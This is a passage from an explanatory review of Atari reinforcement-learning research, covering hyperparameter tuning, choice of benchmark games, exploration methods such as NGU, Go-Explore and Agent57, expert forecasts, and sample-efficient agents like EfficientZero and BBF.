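In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how tuning affects offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded play. For most algorithms, they tried about 200 combinations of settings on each dataset. Changing the settings caused more variation than changing the random seed in 92% of the pairings of algorithm and dataset they examined, or 83% when they left out extreme results. A paper that reports five runs of one badly chosen setting therefore misses the usually larger variation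 between settings.

The best quarter of the settings differed from one another about as much as repeated runs did, so the problem is mainly too little searching. On the Atari data, 10 to 25 trials brought the ranking of algorithms close to its final order, although the best scores kept rising. After tuning, the top method on Atari was a very simple one that copies the actions in the best-scoring part of the recordings.

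Omi and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each dataset, the opposite of the 2013 plan, and scored each one by the average of its best quarter of settings instead of its single best result. This is fair in the sense that no algorithm gets more tuning than its rivals, but it measures how well an algorithm can do when someone tunes it for the task. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to know how well an algorithm would do on a game nobody had tuned it for, which requires testing it on games that played no part in the tuning.

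### How the choice of games changes the winner

Many papers test on fewer than 57 games to save computing time, and the choice of games can determine which algorithm comes out ahead. In the benchmark scores that Machado and colleagues published, DQN beat Blob-PROST after 200 million frames in four of the five original tuning games, losing only in Asterix. Over the full 60 games, each algorithm won about equally often. Someone who preferred Blob-PROST could choose Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone, Berzerk and Bowling, where it had the higher score in every game.

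A small set of games can make one algorithm look better than an equally good one, even if nobody chose the games to favour it. If two algorithms each win 30 of 60 games and someone draws five games at random, one of them will lead 4–1 or 5–0 about 35% of the time.

In Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow, the ranking also depended on which games were used, although every subset had five runs per game and confidence intervals. The intervals covered only random variation between runs, so they didn't show that the ranking would change with other games.

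Omi and colleagues estimated how often it happens. From 57 datasets they drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often the winner differed from the winner on the full set, under both of their summary measures:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets the rate was still about 10%. These figures come from continuous-control tasks such as simulated robots, so the rates for Atari may differ. The study also compared ten algorithms, some of them close together at the top, and a comparison between two agents of very different strength would be more stable. The kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks. An algorithm called CQL came last on the continuous-control tasks but third on Atari.

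In 2023, Aitchison and colleagues tried to solve the problem by using statistics to choose a small subset of games. Results on their Atari-5 and Atari-10, sets of five and ten games, predict an agent's result on the whole suite and tend to rank agents correctly. This is much better than picking five games by habit, and it lets a group with little computing power roughly estimate how its agent compares.

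The subsets predict an overall summary of an agent's scores, so they give little information about how it does on any particular kind of game. The prediction also depends on how past agents' scores relate across games, and a new kind of agent may not follow the same pattern. If everyone develops algorithms on the same five games, those games also become a tuning set, and scores on them will start to overstate performance on the rest.

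Researchers haven't settled on Atari-5 or any other selection of games. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, used seven Atari games, which they describe as a standard subset, to test an agent that learns to carry out plans generated by a video model. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), whose *Endpoint Replay* aims to shrink DQN's replay memory, used the Atari-5 games plus seven others chosen for variety. Lintunen and Machado used the "challenging set", ten games on which progress had been slow. In the discrete-action part of their study, which covers Atari, Omi and colleagues started with 57 datasets and removed five whose recordings contained almost no reward.

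| Study | Games or datasets | Play used for training, per game | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | 7 | 1 million decisions | 3 runs |
| Lintunen and Machado | 10 | 200 million frames | 5 runs |
| Panahi and colleagues | 12 | 50 million frames | 10 runs |
| Omi and colleagues | 52 | 100,000 recorded steps | up to 200 settings |

Each choice makes sense for its study. Omi and colleagues, for example, put the recorded play at 100% and random play at 0%, so a dataset with almost no reward would have meant dividing by nearly zero. But the results aren't directly comparable. Lintunen and Machado's agent reached a median of 69% of the human tester's level on the ten hard games, far below the roughly 200% that Rainbow's designers published for the full suite. Yet it beat Rainbow on those ten games. Its median is low because the games are difficult, and its lead may not extend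 to the other 47.

Panahi and colleagues report a closer result. Their method stores a tenth of the usual million steps of experience, and it did better than the full-sized memory in six of the 12 games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. Replacing one game could have reversed the count. The finding that a much smaller memory can roughly match the large one is safer, because it doesn't depend on which one is ahead.

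## Games with rare or late rewards, and the first agent above the human score on all 57

The ten games on which Lintunen and Machado tested their agent are hard for two main reasons. In some, an agent rarely finds a reward to learn from, a problem researchers call exploration. In others, the reward comes so late that the agent can't tell which actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment.

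### Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns nothing before reaching the first key, which Lintunen and Machado say takes about 70 joystick decisions in the right order, or 280 frames. Badia, Piot and colleagues write in *Agent57* (2020) that in hard-exploration games in general, the first reward may take hundreds of actions. In the original ALE tests, random play averaged 0.3 points, so it reached the 100-point key roughly once in 300 episodes.

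An agent that has never received a reward estimates the value of every action at zero. That estimate is correct for everything the agent has seen, so the learning rule has nothing to adjust. Finding one key by luck doesn't solve the problem, because the next reward requires another long sequence of correct moves. To finish the first level, the player has to visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms, collect at least three of the four keys, and save two of them for the end.

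In Skiing, the player skis downhill through a series of gates. The score is minus the time taken, in hundredths of a second, and the game adds five seconds at the finish for every missed gate. A bad skier gets plenty of these penalties, so they are easy to find, but they arrive long after the mistakes. If the agent misses a gate 40 seconds, or 600 decisions, before the finish, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the 500-point penalty to about 1 point at the moment of the mistake. A factor of 0.997 reduces it to about 82 points, and 0.9999 to about 471.

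Raising the discount factor for every game isn't a good solution. Badia and colleagues tried a value of 0.9999 on a version of R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent. Its Skiing score rose from about −14,600 to −4,596, close to the human tester's −4,337, but the same setting made learning very unstable across the full set of games.

### What the averages hid

By the end of 2019, two DeepMind agents had average scores far above the human tester's, but neither beat the tester on all 57 games. R2D2 took Ape-X's design and gave the network a memory, while MuZero planned ahead with a learned model of each game. MuZero's median human-normalised score was 2,382% and its mean was 5,662%, and it beat the tester on 51 games. R2D2 had a lower median (1,936%) and mean (4,622%) but beat the tester on 52.

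The next table shows the six games in which MuZero did not reach the human score. R2D2 also fell below it in the first five. DeepMind later developed Never Give Up (NGU) and Agent57 to do better on these games.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 2,667 | 19,094 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 15,334 | 18,756 |
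| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 18,765 | 100,314 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −17,798 | −24,271 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | 11,248 | 7,254 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,048 | 1,747 | 2,624 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, MuZero did about as well as random play, and in Skiing and Solaris it did much worse. These low scores don't affect the median and barely affect the mean. MuZero's 27,469% in Beam Rider alone adds 482 percentage points to the mean, while raising all six games where it scored below the human tester to the tester's level would add about 12. The low scores do reduce the capped mean, which is 90% for MuZero and 94% for R2D2.

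The count of games won also slightly overstates MuZero's performance, because it includes Tennis, where MuZero's score of 0 may only mean that it never served.

### Rewards for novelty

A common remedy for rare rewards is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Sasikumar's master's thesis, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), traces this to a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, under which an agent assumes that places it knows little about may be good. In a small problem, the program can count the agent's visits to each state and add a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. The bonus is typically proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth of the bonus for the first.

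Plain counting fails on Atari because almost every screen is new. Every unvisited screen has a count of zero and earns the same bonus, even if it differs from a familiar one by a single pixel. In 2016 a DeepMind group led by Bellemare replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability, and looked at how much that probability rises after the agent sees the screen once more. If a screen had appeared *N* times among *n* screens, its probability would go from ρ = *N*/*n* to ρ′ = (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Solving these two equations for *N* gives

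$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen again raises its probability from 1% to 1.98%, the formula gives a count of about 1, so the screen is still nearly new. Sasikumar's version computes the probability from the features that the agent uses to estimate its score, here Blob-PROST, instead of from the raw screen. A screen the agent has never seen then counts as partly familiar if its features are familiar. Sasikumar reports results near the best of the time on several hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge, after at most 100 million frames, compared with 200 million for the rival agents.

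NGU, which DeepMind published in 2020, measures novelty on two time scales:

$$r^{\text{novelty}} = r^{\text{episode}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The first factor compares the current situation with a memory of the current episode, and drops quickly when the agent lingers in one place. The second factor, α, is high for situations that are rare over the whole of training, and fades slowly. If the first factor is 0.2 and α is 3, the agent gets 0.6. If α has fallen to 0.4, the agent still gets 0.2, because values of α below 1 count as 1. Since the episode memory starts empty every episode, the agent always has some reason to walk through familiar rooms, which it has to do to reach new ones.

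NGU beat the human tester in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where MuZero and R2D2 had not, but it did badly in some games that were easy for them. In Ice Hockey it scored −3 to R2D2's 87. Its exploring policy skated around the rink, finding new arrangements of players, instead of scoring goals. In Surround, where two players try to trap each other, NGU played close to randomly. It also beat the tester in 51 games, but fell short in different ones.

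### Go-Explore: go back first, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber AI Labs argued in 2019 that agents rewarded for novelty have trouble getting back to the edge of the area they have explored. An agent may use up the novelty bonus along a route, start exploring elsewhere, and then have no incentive to return. Even if it tries to return, the random actions meant for exploring can kill it on the way.

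Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations it has reached, and treats screens that look alike when shrunk to a very coarse picture as the same. It repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those it has seldom explored from.
2. It restores the emulator to the saved state, so getting there takes no skill.
3. It plays random actions from there for a while.
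4. It adds any new situations to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a better way to the same place.

This produces a list of joystick actions, much like the one the Brute memorises, which would fail under sticky actions. A second stage therefore trains a neural network to play the game under random disturbances. It starts the network near the end of the recorded run, where the reward is close, and moves the starting point earlier as the network succeeds.

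Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With added knowledge of the games, it averaged more than 650,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and almost 60,000 in Pitfall!. The final network earned these scores by playing from the start of the game, like any other agent. But during training, the method has to save and restore the emulator's state, which a robot or a human player can't do. Badia and colleagues class it with methods that sidestep the exploration problem.

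### How Agent57 works

Badia and colleagues built Agent57 on NGU. Like NGU, it learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight β on novelty and its own discount factor γ. The policies range from a greedy one, which ignores novelty (β = 0) and has a γ of 0.9999, to the most exploratory one, which has a β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.99. A policy looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead, which is 10,000 decisions (11 minutes of play) for the greedy policy and 100 decisions (7 seconds) for the most exploratory one.

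NGU used a single network to estimate values for all 32 policies. Agent57 uses two networks, one for the game's reward and one for novelty, and adds their estimates:

$$Q(x, a, j) = Q^{\text{game}}(x, a, j) + \beta_j\, Q^{\text{novelty}}(x, a, j)$$

Here *x* is what the agent sees, *a* is an action and *j* is the number of the policy. The two rewards differ in size and in how often they arrive, and the split lets each network adapt to its own. In theory, adding the two estimates gives the same result as estimating the combined reward directly, because a value estimate is a reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

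Badia and colleagues compared a single network with a pair of networks, one for reward and one for novelty, in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that maximizes reward should walk straight to the coin, while one that maximizes novelty should avoid it and visit all the other squares. As they raised the weight on novelty, the single network increasingly failed to learn the direct route, while the pair still learned it. Surround has a similar structure, because trapping the opponent wins a point but ends the round. Splitting NGU's network raised its score in that game from near random to nearly perfect.

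The other change concerns which policy to play. NGU picked one of the 32 at random for each episode, so it spent as much time on useless policies as on good ones. Agent57 treats the choice as a *bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each of its 256 parallel players keeps the scores of its last 160 episodes and chooses the policy with the highest value of

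$$\hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_j}}$$

where μ̂ is the policy's average game score over those episodes and *N* is how often the player has used it. Half the time, the player ignores the formula and picks at random. The second term is at most 1, so in games with scores in the thousands the random picks must do nearly all of the trying out. Old episodes drop out of the average because a policy's quality changes as the networks learn.

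The bandit's choices differed between games. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar and Crazy Climber, it tended to choose exploratory policies early and greedier ones later. In James Bond, a version of R2D2 without the bandit finished the game with about 30,000 points. With the bandit, the agent learned to delay finishing and collected about 140,000.

Agent57 also learns from stretches of 160 decisions instead of R2D2's usual 80, so its memory can connect events up to about 11 seconds apart. The longer stretches helped most in Solaris, where they raised the score from 17,254 to 44,200.

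### What Agent57 achieved, and where it was weaker

Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 games. It passed the tester's score on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play. The hard-exploration games took longer, and it passed Skiing last, after 78 billion frames. A high discount factor makes the outcomes the agent learns from vary more, so it needed more data to average out the variation.

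The result in Skiing is also the least secure. Agent57 scored −4,203 against the human tester's −4,337, and its six training runs varied by about 600 points. Badia and colleagues reported the highest average the six runs reached at any point in training, which pushes scores up. They also trained without sticky actions. Under a stricter protocol, Agent57 might have beaten the human score in only 56 games, though its margins in most other games are far too large for the protocol to change the outcome.

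Agent57's mean score of 4,766% and median of 1,933% were both well below MuZero's. In the published scores, MuZero did better in 33 games and Agent57 in 23, and they tied in Boxing. In Asteroids, MuZero scored 6.8 million to Agent57's 151,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored half as much as NGU. Badia and colleagues accept that there is a lot of room for improvement above the tester's score, and suggest that planning, which MuZero does, might help.

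A comparison variant gave R2D2 the bandit and a range of discount factors, but no reward for novelty. It beat the tester on 54 games, including Skiing and Solaris, and had a higher mean and median than Agent57. It fell short of the tester only in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Choosing the right discount factor for each game was therefore enough for the late rewards, but the games with rare rewards needed the novelty bonus, which lowered Agent57's scores in other games.

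### The date against the forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things. One milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. The combined forecast of the 38 researchers who got this question was a 50% chance that it would be feasible within 8.8 years, or by early 2025. DeepMind published Agent57 in March 2020, less than four years after the survey.

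How wrong the 2016 forecast was depends on how one combines the respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) instead took the median of the curves' two parameters, which they considered more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. This method moves the 2016 forecast to late 2033. Their own survey, conducted mostly in autumn 2019, produced a forecast of 2024, but Agent57 appeared only about six months later.

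This doesn't show that the researchers underestimated progress in general. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 answers implied about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, but they counted only two, Atari and poker, both earlier than forecast. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best people at Angry Birds first, by about 2020, but it still had not.

A forecast like this can be scored because the milestone names a task and a standard, but scoring it still took some judgement. "All Atari games" was taken to mean the usual 57 out of more than 500, and "professional game testers" to mean one tester's average scores. The survey also asked when a leading lab *could* do it within a year if it tried, which is earlier than the date one actually did. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), kept every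 task from 2016 whether or not anyone had achieved it, so some respondents were still forecasting the Atari milestone three years after Agent57.

The 2016 survey's second Atari milestone was to beat novices on half the games after 20 minutes of practice, which was forecast to take 6.6 years, or until about the start of 2023. Agent57's result doesn't show whether this milestone was reached, because the agent had decades of practice.

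### Wayfarer: skills learned from one stream of play

In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer, an agent that plays a single copy of the game for 200 million frames. To explore, it learns skills that last for several decisions, such as crossing a room, without being told which skills are useful.

Wayfarer has three networks. The first gives each screen five numbers, which it learns from the agent's own play. Each number *u* should change as little as possible between situations that follow one another, which means making this sum small:

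$$\sum_{s,\,s'} w_{s,s'}\,\big(u(s) - u(s')\big)^2$$

The weight *w* is large if play often leads directly from situation *s* to *s′*. Two other conditions rule out the useless answer of giving every situation the same number, and make the five numbers differ from one another. Suppose the agent spends its time in two rooms and seldom passes through the door between them. A number that is +1 throughout one room and −1 throughout the other changes only at the door, so the sum is small.

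The second network learns two skills for each number, one that raises it and one that lowers it, for a total of ten skills. In the example, these skills would move the player through the door in one direction or the other. The third network learns from the game's reward and chooses among the 18 joystick actions and the ten skills. A skill has a 20% chance of ending at each decision, so it lasts five decisions on average.

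A number that changes slowly may have nothing to do with the player. In Freeway, an early version learned to track the two slowest cars, and it makes no sense to reward a skill for the movement of cars it doesn't control. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the first network to predict from two screens which action the agent took after the first screen. With this addition, the number that changed most slowly followed the chicken's position on the road.

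When Lintunen and Machado switched off the random ending, one skill in Private Eye took the detective through streets and parks to a gun he needs, 6% of the way through training. Getting there takes about 600 correct joystick decisions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent tended to use skills in newly discovered rooms and joystick actions in rooms it knew. Two skills it had learned in the first room also worked in rooms it had never seen, though Lintunen and Machado offer this only as an anecdote.

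The table compares Wayfarer's average scores with those of Rainbow, IQN (a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards) and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside that model.

| Game | Human tester | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
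| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |
| **Median, human-normalised** | 100% | 13% | 23% | 40% | 69% |
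| **Mean, human-normalised** | 100% | 48% | 49% | 58% | 54% |

Wayfarer has the highest score in only three games, but two of them are Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where Rainbow and IQN learned almost nothing. It has a large lead by the median but none by the mean, which Beam Rider raises for DreamerV3. Lintunen and Machado therefore claim only to match DreamerV3. Their comparison with Rainbow and IQN is probably a little unfair to Wayfarer, because those two agents' scores come from runs without sticky actions, with the reduced action sets and with information about lost lives.

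The skills account for part of the result. In shorter tests of 100 million frames, with three runs per game, Wayfarer's median was 2.5 times that of a version without skills, and its mean was 1.2 times as high. An agent that used the skills only to explore, without learning their value, did about as well as Wayfarer in the hardest exploration games but worse overall.

Late rewards remain a weakness. Wayfarer's discount factor is 0.99, so a penalty 40 seconds away has almost no effect on its choices, and it did far worse than random play in Skiing. MuZero and DreamerV3 scored within 300 points of it, so all three may have settled on the same bad strategy. Within the first fifth of training on Pitfall!, Wayfarer discovered skills for crossing a deadly puddle and jumping over holes, but it never got a positive score. Agent57 averaged 18,756 there, but it used billions of frames and played without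 sticky actions.

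## Learning from about two hours of play

Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 games, but it needed 78 billion frames, while the tester had practised each game for about two hours. Once agents could match the tester given enough play, many researchers began trying to reduce the amount of play they needed. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that a simulator can supply almost any amount of experience, but a robot or a hospital can't. They note that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, played 21 million games in training, which would take a professional playing five games a day 11,500 years.

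Sample efficiency is how much an agent learns from a given amount of play. Researchers measure it either by comparing scores after a fixed amount of play or by counting the frames an agent needs to reach a target score.

### The Atari 100k test

The standard test with a fixed budget comes from Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. An agent starts from scratch on each of 26 games and may take 100,000 steps in each. At four frames per step this is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, a 500th of the usual budget. (Their own agent took slightly more, 102,400 steps.)

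Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games in which their agent or Rainbow did better than random play within the budget. This left out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture. The choice is sensible because a game in which every agent scores zero can't separate good agents from bad ones, but an average over these 26 games overstates how well the same agents would do on the full suite. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a tight budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. They also doubt that an agent can learn some of the other games from scratch in two hours.

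### SimPLe: practising inside a learned game

Kaiser and colleagues thought that people learn games quickly partly because they can predict what their actions will do. Their agent, SimPLe, therefore learns to imitate the game. A neural network takes the four latest pictures and an action, and predicts the next picture and the reward. SimPLe then repeats three steps 15 times:

1. It plays the real game for 6,400 steps and records what happens.
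2. It trains the predicting network on everything recorded so far.
3. It practises inside the imitation for about 800,000 steps, using the PPO algorithm.

By the end it has taken 15.2 million practice steps in the imitation, about 150 for every real one.

Small errors in the imitation grow because each predicted picture becomes the input for the next. SimPLe therefore practises in stretches of only 50 steps, each starting from a real recorded screen. At the end of a stretch it adds its estimate of the reward still to come, since otherwise it would learn nothing about rewards more than 50 steps away.

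Small objects such as the ball in Pong caused another problem. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a network can get nearly every pixel right without drawing it. In one version, Kaiser and colleagues ignored the error on any pixel that the network already predicted with more than 97% confidence, which left the ball as one of the few things still to learn. In Kung-Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player clears a group of opponents, but the next group varies. A network that makes a single prediction tends to draw a blur of all the possible opponents, so the researchers added random bits that let it draw one group sharply.

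SimPLe beat random play in every game except Bank Heist. In Freeway, Rainbow needed more than ten times as much play to reach the same score. But SimPLe was far from human level, with a median human-normalised score of 14.4%. Its advantage over ordinary PPO had also disappeared by 500,000 steps.

### The dispute over Rainbow

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted that the learned model was responsible for SimPLe's results. They argued that a replay memory is already a kind of model, because it holds exactly what happened after each recorded screen and action, while a trained network only approximates it. If an agent uses its model only to generate steps from recorded screens, an imperfect model should therefore do no better than the memory itself. This argument alone couldn't settle the matter, because SimPLe's practice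 runs last 50 steps and so go beyond the recorded screens.

They tested it by adjusting Rainbow for a small budget. Their version learned after every step instead of every fourth, and it started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, which would have been a fifth of the whole budget. Like A3C's advantage, Rainbow's learning target adds up the recorded rewards over several steps and then uses the network's own estimate for the rest. They raised the number of steps from 3 to 20. If a shot hits an alien 15 decisions after the agent fired, a 20-step target includes that reward the first time the agent learns from the shot. With a 3-step target, the reward moves back only a few decisions at a time, over several rounds of learning. But the longer target also includes more actions that the agent might no longer choose.

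The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 steps. By 100,000 steps its median was about 25% higher, and it had the better score in 17 of the 26 games. It did this with 3.2 million replayed steps, against SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. (This is the DER algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues later ran 100 times per game in their study of luck.)

Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but for a million steps, so their baseline was badly suited to 100,000. But van Hasselt and colleagues had compared their adjusted Rainbow only with the first version of SimPLe. By Kaiser and colleagues' count, the adjusted Rainbow and the improved SimPLe each did better in 13 games. Castro cites the episode as a lesson about tuning and calls the adjusted Rainbow "significantly stronger", which fits the comparison with the first version but not the second. The lesson still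 holds, since changing a few settings had helped as much as a new method.

Van Hasselt and colleagues did expect a learned model to help an agent choose its next action by looking ahead from the current screen. The agent's memory usually doesn't contain that exact screen, and even if it did, it would hold only the action the agent took that time. In a small maze, their agent finished in fewer steps the further ahead it looked.

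### EfficientZero: searching in a learned model

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, an agent that looks ahead in this way. It is based on MuZero, which turns the screen into a list of numbers (a *hidden state*) and predicts how that list will change after each action, without generating images of future screens. MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions before it acts. It did poorly when Ye and colleagues gave it only two hours of play, and they traced this to three problems.

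- MuZero's model learns only from rewards, estimated values and the results of its own searches. A reward is a single number, and usually 0. EfficientZero also adjusts its prediction of the next hidden state to match the one it computes from the real next screen. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when nobody scores.
- The exact moment of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, it is easy to see that a paddle which doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. The search needs only the total, so EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over the next few steps.
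- Recorded play soon becomes out of date, because the agent has since learned to choose differently. EfficientZero starts from the recorded rewards and uses its current model to estimate what would follow.

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human tester on both mean and median score after two hours of play, reaching 194.3% and 109.0%. DQN reached 220% and 96% on the same games, after 500 times as much play. However, EfficientZero's search takes a lot of computing, and each game needed about 512 processor cores and four graphics processors for eight and a half hours.

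### BBF: more learning from each step

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) got a similar result without search. Its agent, BBF, builds on DQN and Rainbow. BBF updates its network eight times after every decision, while the 2015 DQN made one update every four decisions, so BBF makes 32 times as many updates from the same amount of play.

A network that learns this often from so few records tends to overfit to the earliest ones. BBF counters this by partly resetting its network every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. It gives the last layers new random weights and moves the weights of the earlier layers halfway towards random values, so a weight of 0.8 with a random target of −0.2 becomes 0.3. The network then relearns from the replay memory, which is left intact.

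After each reset, BBF's learning targets begin with 10 steps of recorded reward and shrink to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, because longer targets speed up learning but lead to less accurate values. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the agent's effective horizon from about 2 seconds of play to 22.

BBF also uses a 15-layer network with each layer four times as wide as usual. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the agent BBF is based on, its scores collapsed. BBF's scores rose with width because it also had the stronger resets, a steady shrinking of the weights towards zero (weight decay), and a slowly changing copy of the network for computing targets. Removing its self-prediction task, which closely resembles EfficientZero's, lowered the score substantially.

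BBF trained for ten hours on half a graphics processor. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, was just above 100%, the human tester's level, which is the basis for the claim that BBF is superhuman after two hours of play. But it beat the tester in only 12 of the 26 games, and by 2023 no agent had reached the human level in all 26 without far more play.

Schwarzer and colleagues also checked whether they had merely tuned BBF to the 26 games. They ran it with sticky actions on these games and on 29 others from the suite. The 29 were much harder for BBF, but they were harder for DQN too, and on both sets BBF after two hours of play scored about as well as DQN after 200 million frames. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the 29 games than on the 26. This is good evidence that the method wasn't fitted to the benchmark, though its scores on the 26 are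 still a poor guide to how it would do on the rest.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen only a little since. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) described the state of the art as EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that also searches before every action. Agents that practise inside a learned model of the game, as SimPLe did, have improved greatly but not caught up. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean of 164.5%, compared with SimPLe's 33%. About 50 of the 164.5 points come from Boxing and Breakout, where the tester's scores are easy to beat.

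DQN's learning target uses the highest of the network's estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 2.0 and the network estimates them at 1.7 and 2.3, the target uses 2.3. Two studies from 2026 train several networks together. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), one network picks the action and a different one estimates its value, so an error in one network matters less.

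The agent also avoids a feedback loop that can inflate its estimates after a reward. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action on both the current screen and the next one, which looks almost identical. If the target then uses the second estimate, each update raises both. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate would climb towards 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The agent therefore excludes the rewarded action when it uses the next screen's estimates to compute the target.

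In the other study, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks side by side, each with its own replay memory, and averaged their estimates. If the five made independent errors, averaging would cut the typical error by more than half. With two updates per decision, the interquartile mean rose from 84% for BBF to 96%. A single BBF network of about the same total size scored 72%, so the gain came from having separate networks. The five networks together took about eight times as much computation as BBF, partly because each network needs the estimates of all five to compute its targets.

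The table shows published human-normalised scores on the 26 games. A dash means the sources used here give no score. BBF appears twice because its score depends on the number of updates.

| Agent | How it learns from little play | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, 2019 | Practises in a learned game | 33% | 14.4% | – |
| DER, 2019 | Rainbow with adjusted settings | 35.0% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
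| EfficientZero, 2021 | Searches in a learned model | 194.3% | 109.0% | – |
| BBF, 2023 | Large network, frequent updates, resets | 224.7% | 91.7% | 104.5% |
| Simulus, 2025 | Practises in a learned game | 164.5% | – | – |
| Ensemble agent, August 2026 | Several networks check one another | 179.9% | 104.5% | 107.0% |
| BBF, two updates per decision | As above | – | – | 84% |
| Five BBF networks, November 2026 | Averages their estimates | – | – | 96% |

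The August agent has the highest interquartile mean here and beat the tester in 14 games, two more than BBF. But its 2.5-point lead could easily be luck, and BBF has the higher mean. Feigenbaum and colleagues lacked the resources to run their agent with eight updates per decision, so they don't know whether it would beat the full BBF. Neither 2026 study includes EfficientZero V2 in its results, so there is no clear record holder. Many new methods are designed for other goals and score much lower. *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, reports a mean of 93%.

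### MEME and the full set of 57 games

Reaching the tester's level on all 57 games takes much longer than two hours, even with the fastest method. MEME, which Kapturowski and colleagues built from Agent57, needed 390 million frames. That is 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed, but nearly 1,000 times the Atari 100k budget.

The 200-fold figure depends on the slowest game. MEME needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57 on average across the games, and 35 times fewer in the median game. The reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

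Kapturowski and colleagues made four main changes. The first reduces the delay caused by DQN's target network. Because that network is a frozen copy, the agent can't build on a new discovery until a newer copy replaces it. MEME computes its targets with the current network instead, and skips an update if the current estimate is already more than a permitted distance from the frozen copy's and the update would move it further away. For example, if the copy's estimate is 2.0, the current one is 3.5, and the permitted distance is 1, MEME ignores a target of 4.0 but learns from a target of 2.5.

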